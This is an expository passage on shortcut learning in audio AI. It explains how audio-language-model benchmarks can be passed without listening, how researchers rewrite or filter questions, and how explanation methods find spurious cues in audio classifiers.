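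Researchers mostly test these models with multiple-choice questions. Each item has a recording, a question about it and usually four options, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark *MMAU* (2024) uses this format to test 27 skills on 10,000 clips of speech, music and environmental sound. *AudioRSI* (2026) still uses 1,000 of the MMAU questions as its main test and describes this as common practice.

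### A question that gives away its answer

In this invented example, the question is "Which instrument plays the solo?"

| Option | Type of option |
|---|---|
| Synthesiser | Wrong, but related to the question |
| A lively bluegrass feel | True of the recording, but doesn't answer the question |
| Banjo | Right |
| Sung in Italian | Wrong and unrelated to the question |

Two of the options aren't instruments, so a model without the recording can rule them out and has an even chance of guessing correctly. It can then use the bluegrass option to choose the banjo, because bluegrass bands often have a banjo and rarely a synthesiser.

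The three types of wrong option come from *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,187 questions about 644 pieces of music. A language model wrote the questions from people's descriptions of the music, and 222 paid annotators checked them while listening. The annotators could confirm that an answer was right, but because they all heard the music, they couldn't show that answering the question required hearing it.

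### Text-only and replaced-audio tests

Two checks can reveal such questions. In a text-only test, the researcher gives the questions and options to a language model that cannot process sound. In a replaced-audio test, the researcher keeps the audio model but replaces each recording with noise, silence or an unrelated clip. If the score stays well above chance in either test, some of the answers can be guessed from the wording. Unlike the silence-only test for clinical speech, neither check requires training a new classifier.

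A low score is harder to interpret, because a model may refuse to answer. On the Spanish speech benchmark *ESCUCHA* (2026), one text-only model scored 41%, where guessing would give 23%. Two others scored 23.8% and 19.5%, but they had refused 53% and 32% of the questions, and refusals counted as errors. The model that refused 53% must have got more than 40% of its answers right. Replacing the audio with silence can also disturb a model's output, so some researchers omit the audio input.

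### MuChoMusic without the music

Weck and colleagues tested five audio models. The best, Qwen-Audio, scored 51.4%. When they replaced the music with noise or a random track, only Qwen-Audio and another model, SALMONN, did significantly worse. One of the other three had scored only 21.1% with the right music, partly because many of its outputs matched none of the answer options. It had little accuracy to lose, so the lack of a significant drop doesn't show that it was succeeding through text.

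In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the same questions to 11 text-only models. Eight scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%, higher than Qwen-Audio. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of these models were far larger than the audio models, and the team had instructed them to guess and to think step by step. But two of the eight were about the same size as the audio models.

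One of those two was Llama 3 8B, from which other researchers had built the audio model OpenMU. OpenMU scored lower than Llama despite having access to the music. Training on audio may have damaged OpenMU's general ability to answer questions, so its lower score doesn't show that the music was useless to it. The team couldn't complete the noise test on OpenMU because it refused to answer.

### General audio benchmarks

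Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, ran eight audio models with and without recordings, and also ran the text-only models on which they were based. These are the average accuracies on multiple-choice questions:

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Text-only base models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 29.3% |
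| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% |

The team concluded that the models kept 60% to 72% of their scores without audio. These percentages exaggerate the problem, because guessing alone would get 36% of the average score on MMAU. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the models kept about 45% on MMAU, 42% on MMAU-Pro and 18% on MMAR.

The team used 25% as the guessing rate for MMAR. But according to *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), 17.1% of MMAR's questions have only two options, which raises the rate to the 29.3% in the table. On average, the text-only models therefore did hardly better than guessing on MMAR.

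Removing the audio affected some models and types of question much more than others. Audio Flamingo 3's score on MMAU fell from 75.0% to 60.9%, while DeSTA-2.5's fell from 65.2% to 28.1%. A researcher who had tested only DeSTA-2.5 might have concluded that MMAU's questions require listening. The average score fell by 27.7 points on MMAU's speech questions, but by only 2.9 on MMAU-Pro's questions about environmental sound. The wording of some questions gives away the answer, as in an MMAU question that asks for the source of "the moo sound".

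Foo and colleagues also divided each clip into two to five pieces and tested the pieces separately. Of the questions that a model answered correctly only with audio, just 3% to 4% could not be answered from any single piece. This probably understates how often a model needs the whole clip, because a question counted as answerable if any piece produced the right answer. A model that guessed at random on each of five pieces would be right at least once for 76% of four-option questions.

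Newer benchmarks have reduced the problem to varying degrees. On the medical benchmark *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with audio and 38.1% without it. In *Music I Care About* (2026), which generates questions automatically from a user's choice of music, models did much worse without the music but still better than chance.

Even when a question writer is told to require listening, many of the questions can be answered without it. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, He, Du and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 571,118 training questions, with instructions to make them impossible to answer without the audio. They then gave three audio models the questions with 30 seconds of silence in place of the audio. For 54.8% of the questions, at least two of the three models answered correctly, compared with about 16% expected from independent guessing.

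A language model sorted these questions by how the answer could be found without the audio. In 31% of cases the answer followed from the wording, and in the other 69% it required general knowledge, such as which sounds usually occur together. The second type is harder to remove because real recordings tend to contain the usual combinations.

### Rewriting the wrong options

Zang and colleagues kept MuChoMusic's recordings, questions and right answers but replaced the wrong options. They measured each question's need for audio with a "perceptual index":

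PI = (probability a text-only model gives the wrong options) / (probability it gives all the options)

If a text-only model gave "Banjo" a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, the index would be 0.3. With no preference among the four it would be 0.75. The rewriting worked as follows:

1. A language model generated dozens of plausible wrong options for each question.
2. A text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, compared them in random groups of three, alongside the right answer.
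3. The most tempting wrong option from each group went through to the next round, until four remained.
4. The team tested each question four times, leaving out a different one of the four each time.

For a question about what provides a rock song's rhythm, the right answer was "Quick drumming rhythm". The original wrong options included "Lyrical depth" and "Soulful melody", and the new ones included "Walking bass line" and "Tambourine shuffle". The index for this question rose from 0.05 to 0.97, and the benchmark's average rose from 0.43 to 0.86.

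Afterwards the text-only models scored close to chance, and so did the audio models when given noise. OpenMU, which had scored below Llama 3 8B on the original benchmark, finished fourth of the 15 models, while Llama finished twelfth. The original benchmark was therefore misleading about whether adding audio had improved the model's understanding of music. The order of the text-only models on the new version means little, since nearly all of them scored close to chance.

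Qwen 2.5 7B's low score is partly a result of the selection method, because the wrong options were selected for misleading that model. The low scores of the other ten text-only models are better evidence. But an average index above 0.75 means that Qwen 2.5 7B now tends to favor wrong answers, and that pattern could become a cue. Rewriting can also leave new clues in the wording. For one question, the right answer is "String section and bansuri flute", and all four new wrong options begin with "Bansuri flute and".

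The annotators who validated the original questions hadn't checked the new wrong options against the music, so some may be true. For example, a song can have both quick drumming and a walking bass line. New wrong options also can't fix a bad question, such as the two in the benchmark whose right answer is "Not specified in the description".

### Filtering out questions

Instead of rewriting questions, researchers can discard the ones that don't require listening. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5*, describe a competition whose organisers filtered questions in four steps:

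1. They gave several audio models silence and discarded a question if more than one model answered it correctly.
2. They discarded a question if the right answer was the option that a model found most likely with silence.
3. They discarded a question if a text-only model answered it correctly.
4. People listened to the recording and checked the right answer and the wrong options.

On the final test of 3,000 questions, the best of 36 entries scored 58.3% and the median was 50.9%. The organisers also made a development set, partly from MMAU and MMAR questions that had passed the filter. Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 62.5% on this set, whereas Foo and colleagues measured its accuracy at 77.4% on the full MMAU set they used and 69.7% on MMAR. The sets and prompts differ, so the gap isn't a precise measure of what filtering removed.

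The third filtering step alone discards some questions that do require listening, because a text-only model that guesses will get a quarter of four-option questions right. The first three steps are also more likely to keep a question if its marked answer is wrong, because a sensible guess won't match it. All 36 entries missed the same 233 questions. The organisers plausibly attribute this to weaknesses shared by the six models the entries were based on, but some of the marked answers could also be wrong despite the human check.

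Changing the question format can also make guessing less useful. In *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian audio, reducing the options from ten to four raised the strongest model's score by 9.9 points and weaker models' scores by up to 18.5. Most of this is luck, since random guessing would score 15 points higher with four options. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ask some questions without options and put others in chains of three, where a model gets credit only up to its first mistake. Guessing scores 10.9% on such a chain.

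### What models learn from these questions

Developers also train audio models on multiple-choice questions, so a leak can affect the model as well as its score. In *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-Audio by rewarding right answers. Its MMAU score rose by 14.8 points when tested with real audio and by 11.2 points when tested with silence, so the benefit of having the audio grew by only 3.6 points. When the team replaced all the training audio with silence, the model still gained 7.6 points on real recordings.

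Part of the gain came from learning the format. The share of the model's outputs that matched none of the options fell from 17.2% before training to 7.6% afterwards. This could account for up to 9.6 of the 14.8 points, even if the questions contained no shortcuts. The gains largely disappeared when the team removed the options and asked for free answers. This supports the team's view that the models had learned to use the format, although the training also gave them no practice with free answers.

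Filtering the training questions didn't stop a model from getting better at answering without the audio. Chen and colleagues tested a model whose final training used questions selected for their dependence on audio. After this training, its MMAU score was 5.0 points higher with the audio and 6.4 points higher with silence in place of the audio.

### Whether a given model listens

Whether a benchmark can be passed without listening and whether a particular model listens are separate questions, though they are easily confused. One text-only model that scores well above chance is enough to show that a benchmark can be passed without listening. The benchmark then lacks construct validity as a test of listening, regardless of how any audio model answers it. Showing that a benchmark does require listening takes more work, because researchers need to test several strong models without the audio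 and make sure they don't refuse to answer.

A text-only model's score is no evidence that an audio model ignores the recording. An audio model may recognise a cow from its sound even though the word "moo" in the text would have been enough. To find out whether a model uses the audio, researchers have to change the recording and check whether the same model's answers change. By this test, the eight models that Foo and colleagues studied used the audio, since each scored higher on MMAU with it than without it. The higher scores don't establish how the models reached any particular answer.

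Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, tested individual answers. They mixed two or three everyday sounds, asked eight models whether a particular one was present, and then removed each sound in turn. Because they had made the mixtures themselves, they could remove one sound completely without changing the others. Of the correct "yes" answers, 27.3% were still "yes" after the team removed the sound in question.

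Some of those errors may only mean that a model says "yes" too readily. The team therefore compared the model's scores for "yes" across all versions of a mixture:

H = (lowest score among versions with the sound) − (score of the version without it)

If H is zero or less, no single threshold can separate the versions with the sound from the one without it. In one mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni-30B's score for the door was 3.63. Removing the door lowered the score to 2.87, while removing the footsteps lowered it to 0.88, so H was 0.88 − 2.87 = −1.99. The model had answered correctly, but its score depended more on the footsteps than on the door.

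This happened with 6.3% of correct answers overall. The share rose from 4.9% to 8.4% as the other sounds became louder relative to the one being asked about. The models therefore usually used the right sound for these simple questions. The experiment doesn't show whether they do so for harder questions about music or speech.

In ordinary recordings, researchers can't remove a sound so cleanly, so *Does Location Matter?* (2026) quietens the few seconds where the sound is most likely to be. In one clip, this lowered a model's probability of reporting laughter from 0.905 to 0.133. Quietening an equally long stretch chosen at random, as a control for the editing itself, did not change the model's answer.

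With speech, a model can use the words in a recording and ignore the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) tests for this by varying whether the words and the tone of voice express the same emotion. According to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026), many models do little better than guess on that benchmark when the words give no clue to the emotion.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests models on the same words spoken in two ways, so a model cannot get the answer from a transcript. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 48.7% and 66.4%, depending on how the task was presented, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model that fails such a test may still be using the audio, but only to identify the words.

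A model may also gain almost nothing from the audio even when a benchmark requires listening. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) contains 201 questions that require a measurement, such as working out a car's speed from the change in pitch as it passes. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 23.9% without audio, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and only 29.3% with it. When given the measurements in words, it scored 98.5%, so it could do the reasoning but apparently couldn't obtain the measurements from the recordings. It may still have used the recordings, because a model could recognise a passing car and be unable to measure its pitch.

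The models' internal activity suggests that they can also underuse information they already have. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) found a few components whose attention to the audio increased when the audio affected the answer. They used these components to compare a model's internal state when given real audio and when given silence, then amplified the difference as the model answered. This raised two models' accuracy on MMAU by up to 8 points without retraining.

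## Finding cues that nobody suspected

An intervention can only test a cue that somebody already suspects. Researchers first suspected most of the cues described so far after listening to recordings, inspecting waveforms or, for sound below 20 Hz, reading a feature extractor's code. Explanation methods start from a trained classifier and search for the parts of a recording that most affect its output. Nobody has a full list of the cues in ordinary data, so researchers often test these methods on classifiers trained with a planted cue, like those in the spoofing experiments.

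### Masking parts of a recording

A time-localised explanation gives each moment of a recording a score for its influence on the classifier's answer. The usual procedure needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. The investigator divides the recording into short segments, often 100 milliseconds long.
2. Software makes many copies of the recording and masks a random set of segments in each, for example by replacing them with zeros.
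3. The software runs the classifier on every copy and stores the outputs.
4. It fits a simple model that predicts the output from the list of audible segments.
5. The segments with the most influence in the simple model form the explanation.

The simple model is often linear:

output ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if segment i is audible and 0 if it is masked, and wᵢ is the segment's score. Suppose the output is 0.9 when the third segment is audible and 0.1 when it is masked, regardless of the other segments. Then w₃ is 0.8 and the other scores are zero.

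This procedure comes from LIME, an earlier method for images and text, which Mishra, Sturm and Dixon adapted to music in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis* (2017). Their version, SLIME, can also mask frequency bands or blocks of a spectrogram. They tried it on three singing detectors: a convolutional network, a decision tree with 71.4% accuracy, and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) with 76.3% accuracy.

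In two one-second excerpts, somebody sang for only 400 milliseconds and the rest was instrumental. The tree correctly detected singing in both, but four of its six most influential segments contained only instruments, compared with one of six for the forest. The tree may have responded to the onsets of instrumental notes. Two excerpts from one song are too few to judge the classifier as a whole, but this result is a good reason to test it further. Mishra and colleagues also point out that these explanations locate a cue without identifying it. If a voice and a drum sound together, a high score for that segment doesn't indicate which one mattered.

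### The first and last 400 milliseconds

In *Analysing the Predictions of a CNN-based Replay Spoofing Detection System*, Chettri, Mishra and colleagues (2018) used SLIME to look for cues in the corrected ASVspoof 2017 replay data. Their network had an EER of 10.6% on the evaluation set. They divided each four-second input into ten segments and explained the network's prediction for every recording. Across the training, development and evaluation sets, the network correctly detected 5,016 spoofed recordings with over 70% confidence, and the most influential segment in every one was the first or the last.

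The last segment may have mattered because the team repeated short recordings to fill four seconds, which could put a copy of the opening in that segment. Masking frequency bands was less informative. In the examples the team examined most closely, the weights differed little from band to band.

The team then tested the finding by replacing the first and last 400 milliseconds of the correctly detected spoofs with the mostly silent opening of a genuine recording. The EER on the evaluation set rose to 29.8%. This is strong evidence that the network relied on those segments, although a separate test replacing two middle segments would have shown how much of the rise came from the splicing itself.

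Listening to the segments that the explanations had correctly identified as important suggested a cue. The most conspicuous sounds there were like telephone keypad tones, and they occurred in the first 400 milliseconds of 36 of 50 spoofed training files. But when Chettri, Benetos and Sturm later removed the tones, few of their detectors' answers changed.

### Checking explanations against known answers

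An explanation also depends on what replaces the masked segments. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, note that zero does not represent silence in many spectrograms, so filling a quiet passage with zeros can make it louder. They explained a singing detector's predictions for eight excerpts using five fillings, including zeros, noise and the excerpt's average value. For six of the excerpts, no segment or band ranked among the three most influential under all five fillings.

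To find out which filling worked best, they inserted singing into three of the ten segments in each instrumental excerpt. With the average value as filling, the explanation picked exactly those three segments in 34% of cases, compared with 24% for zeros and 7% for the lowest value in the excerpt. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. With the average value, the explanation picked at least two of the three segments in 84% of cases, compared with 18% for guessing. The explanations were therefore informative but often partly wrong.

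Repeating the procedure with new random masks could also change the explanation, and Mishra and colleagues needed about 50,000 masked copies to get fairly stable results. But ten segments allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different masks, so with a fixed filling, an investigator could avoid this variation by trying each mask once.

In *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021), Praher, Prinz and colleagues tested LIME on a similar singing detector. When they drew shapes on spectrograms until the detector reported singing, LIME identified the drawings. They then used an adversary to calculate much subtler changes, and selected excerpts where altering just one of 20 spectrogram blocks reversed the detector's answer. LIME ranked that block first in fewer than half of these excerpts.

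This is better than the 5% expected from guessing, but a user could not tell the right explanations from the wrong ones. The usual quality score, which measures how well the simple model predicts the classifier's outputs, was only slightly higher for the right explanations. The test may be a little too strict, because even though altering the block changed the answer, other blocks could have contributed more to the new answer if the excerpt was already close to the threshold.

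### Coughs in "happy" speech

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, compared explanation methods on sounds whose positions in the audio they knew. The classifiers detected the word "little" in read speech, detected speech, music or dogs in everyday recordings, or counted the kicks in a sequence of drum hits. They scored each explanation by how well it separated segments inside the target sound from segments outside it, measured by ROC-AUC.

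They used three simple models to produce the explanations: a linear model, a random forest, and SHAP, a linear method that weights the masked copies differently. They tried each model with the masked segments filled with zeros and with noise. Every combination did much better than guessing, and the scores for the word "little" were close to 1. The random forest did best on every task, which the team suggests is because linear models cannot adequately represent how segments interact. Noise worked better than zeros for the drums, and zeros worked better for the everyday recordings.

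Earlier studies often scored explanations without known positions, by masking the highest-ranked segments and measuring how much the classifier's output fell. This "faithfulness" score can be misleading. On the drum task, SHAP scored highest but was the worst method at locating the kicks.

The team then added a cough at a random point in every "happy" recording in a collection of emotional speech. The ROC-AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so the new classifier had evidently learned to use the coughs. The random forest with zeros located the coughs with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92. The team did not report trying the other explainers on them, so it is unclear whether a linear model or SHAP would also have found them.

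The team compared this classifier with one trained on the original speech, using one recording. The explanation for the first peaked at the cough, while that for the second peaked at the word "great" and scored the cough lower. This suggests that the method doesn't just mark any unusual sound, although it is only one example.

Bolaños and colleagues argue that such explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who did not know about it. That seems likely for coughs, but the developer would still have to listen to the marked moments in many recordings and notice what they had in common.

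### Describing what recurs

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, automated much of that work:

1. They mask 100-millisecond segments and use a random forest to score each moment of a recording.
2. They keep the highest-scoring 10% of moments and silence the rest.
3. Six audio language models describe the remaining sound in each of 30 recordings per class.
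4. A text-only language model takes each audio model's descriptions and proposes five concepts per class, which must recur within the class and not occur in the others.
5. The team keeps a concept if at least three of the six audio models led to an equivalent one.

To test this, they built datasets with five classes: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class they chose a companion sound, such as laughter for applause, and trained one classifier on target clips that all contained it and another on target clips without it. They selected real recordings in which both sounds occurred rather than mixing in the companion sounds artificially.

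A shortcut counted as learned if the classifier trained with the companion sound did significantly worse when the target clips lacked that sound. The table shows the concepts the pipeline produced and these classifiers' recall, averaged over the target class and all other classes combined.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, Applause |
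| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male Speech, Car Engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, Water Splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird Chirping, Continuous Sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog Barking, Sneezing, Grunting, Whimpering |

The classifiers learned four shortcuts, and the pipeline named three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify the cue but could prompt somebody to listen to the clips. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and no clock appeared among its concepts. No companion sound appeared for the classifiers trained without one either, so the team reports no false alarms.

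That result depends on a narrow definition of a false alarm. For a classifier that had learned no planted shortcut, the team counted the output as correct if it included the target sound, even if it also included other sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, four audio models supported "Beep" and three supported "Applause". The team thinks the beeps were music that the masking had cut off abruptly. A developer who didn't know the right answer might have spent time investigating the beeps.

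The same classifier also produced "Crowd Noise", and 21 of the 30 clips had labels related to crowds. Bolaños and colleagues regard this as a sign that the pipeline can find shortcuts nobody planted. They may be right, but they would need to remove the crowd noise and test the classifier again to find out.

Requiring three models to agree is meant to remove descriptions that one model has invented. But three of the six models belong to the Flamingo family, so an error they share could pass. The rule can also discard correct descriptions. Audio Flamingo Next produced every expected concept by itself, including wind, but a developer working with unknown cues could not have known which model to trust.

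### When the background changes

Another approach is to look for learning methods that rely less on background sounds, whatever those sounds are. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) built a benchmark to test this in few-shot classification, where a system must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples. They paired each of 38 foreground sounds, such as coughing, with four unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner or a thunderstorm. They made the background 8 decibels quieter than the foreground and discarded unsuitable mixtures, which left 16,378 mixtures.

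Each test has five classes, with one or five labelled examples of each. With familiar pairings, the recordings to be classified have the same backgrounds as the examples of their class. With changed pairings, they have different backgrounds, which may be those used in another class's examples. For instance, if the examples pair coughs with a vacuum cleaner and sneezes with thunder, a system that relies on background will label a cough with thunder as a sneeze. The same backgrounds also occur in the training data, so unfamiliar sounds are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

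The next table shows some of the accuracies with five examples per class. Conv64 is a small network, ResNet12 is a deeper one, and CLAP is a large pretrained audio encoder.

| Network | Classifier | Familiar | Changed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 | Ordinary | 75.8% | 63.1% | 12.7 |
| Conv64 | Cosine | 65.2% | 59.2% | 6.0 |
| ResNet12 | Ordinary | 79.4% | 68.6% | 10.8 |
| ResNet12 | Cosine | 76.2% | 65.0% | 11.2 |
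| CLAP | Ordinary | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| CLAP | Cosine | 95.3% | 86.6% | 8.7 |
| CLAP | Proto-LP | 97.4% | 95.7% | 1.8 |

A cosine classifier compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Abu Ayoub and colleagues found that adding backgrounds mainly shortened embeddings rather than changing their direction. For example, if a background shrinks the embedding (8, 6) to (4, 3), the point moves a distance of 5, but the cosine between the two embeddings is 1. This could explain why the cosine classifier had a smaller gap on Conv64.

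The cosine-based classifier had a smaller gap, but it was less accurate than the ordinary one even with changed pairings, at 59.2% against 63.1%. Meta-Baseline, another cosine-based method, is better evidence for the idea because it reached 67.5% with changed pairings and had a gap of 6.5 points.

On ResNet12, the cosine classifier had no advantage. The team says this is because backgrounds also change the direction of embeddings in deeper networks. For large pretrained encoders, they again attribute the gap mainly to embedding length. Their results don't fit this well, because the cosine classifier had a slightly larger gap than the ordinary one on all four large encoders they compared.

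Proto-LP had gaps of only 1.5 to 2.6 points on the large encoders. It labels all the test recordings together, using the similarities among them, so it has more information than a system that must classify each recording as it arrives.

The team also tested several methods on recordings with no background. Accuracy was between the scores for familiar and changed pairings, so familiar backgrounds raised accuracy and misleading ones lowered it. Extra examples did not solve the problem. For the ordinary classifier on Conv64, the gap grew from 6.7 points with one example per class to 12.7 with five, perhaps because more examples strengthened the association with the backgrounds.

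### Cues with no moment to point at

Coughs and laughter are nameable sounds that start and stop within a recording, but many of the cues in earlier cases, such as recording level, background hiss and missing high frequencies, affect the whole file. The differences in microphone, room and preprocessing that Jouaiti and Ma describe in clinical speech datasets can also affect a whole file. The backgrounds in SpurAudio can last for a whole clip too, but the benchmark measures their effect and does not locate them.

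Time-localised explanations are poorly suited to such cues. Suppose a classifier labels a recording "ill" if it detects a certain hiss anywhere in it. Masking 30% of the segments leaves the hiss in the other 70%, so the output never changes and every segment scores zero. If the classifier instead uses the average amount of hiss, every segment gets about the same score. In both cases no segment stands out, but the 2026 pipeline would still keep the top 10% of moments, and the audio language models would probably describe the patient's speech.

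Masking frequency bands might expose a hum at one pitch, but if the cue is the absence of sound above 4 kHz, there is nothing in that range to mask. Masking can also mislead when the cue is the length of the silence before speech. Replacing that silence with zeros doesn't change its length, but masking the first word makes the silence longer, so the explanation could point to the word instead. Zeros can also be a cue themselves, as they were in the replay data.

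The closest experimental evidence comes from images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Several explanation methods could confirm that a network used the tag or stripes if the investigator already suspected them and chose images that contained them. The methods worked poorly for the blur even when the investigator knew about it. Some also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

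The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend such networks for use, on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had not been warned about a possible cue gave a flawed network a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. The explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the network. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to evaluate explanation methods and concludes that some may be able to reveal unknown cues.

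Investigators can look for cues that affect a whole file without using the classifier, by comparing measurements of the recordings in each class. Rubio and colleagues did this with eleven properties of genuine and spoofed speech. This method can reveal a difference in hiss or level, but only if somebody has thought to measure it.
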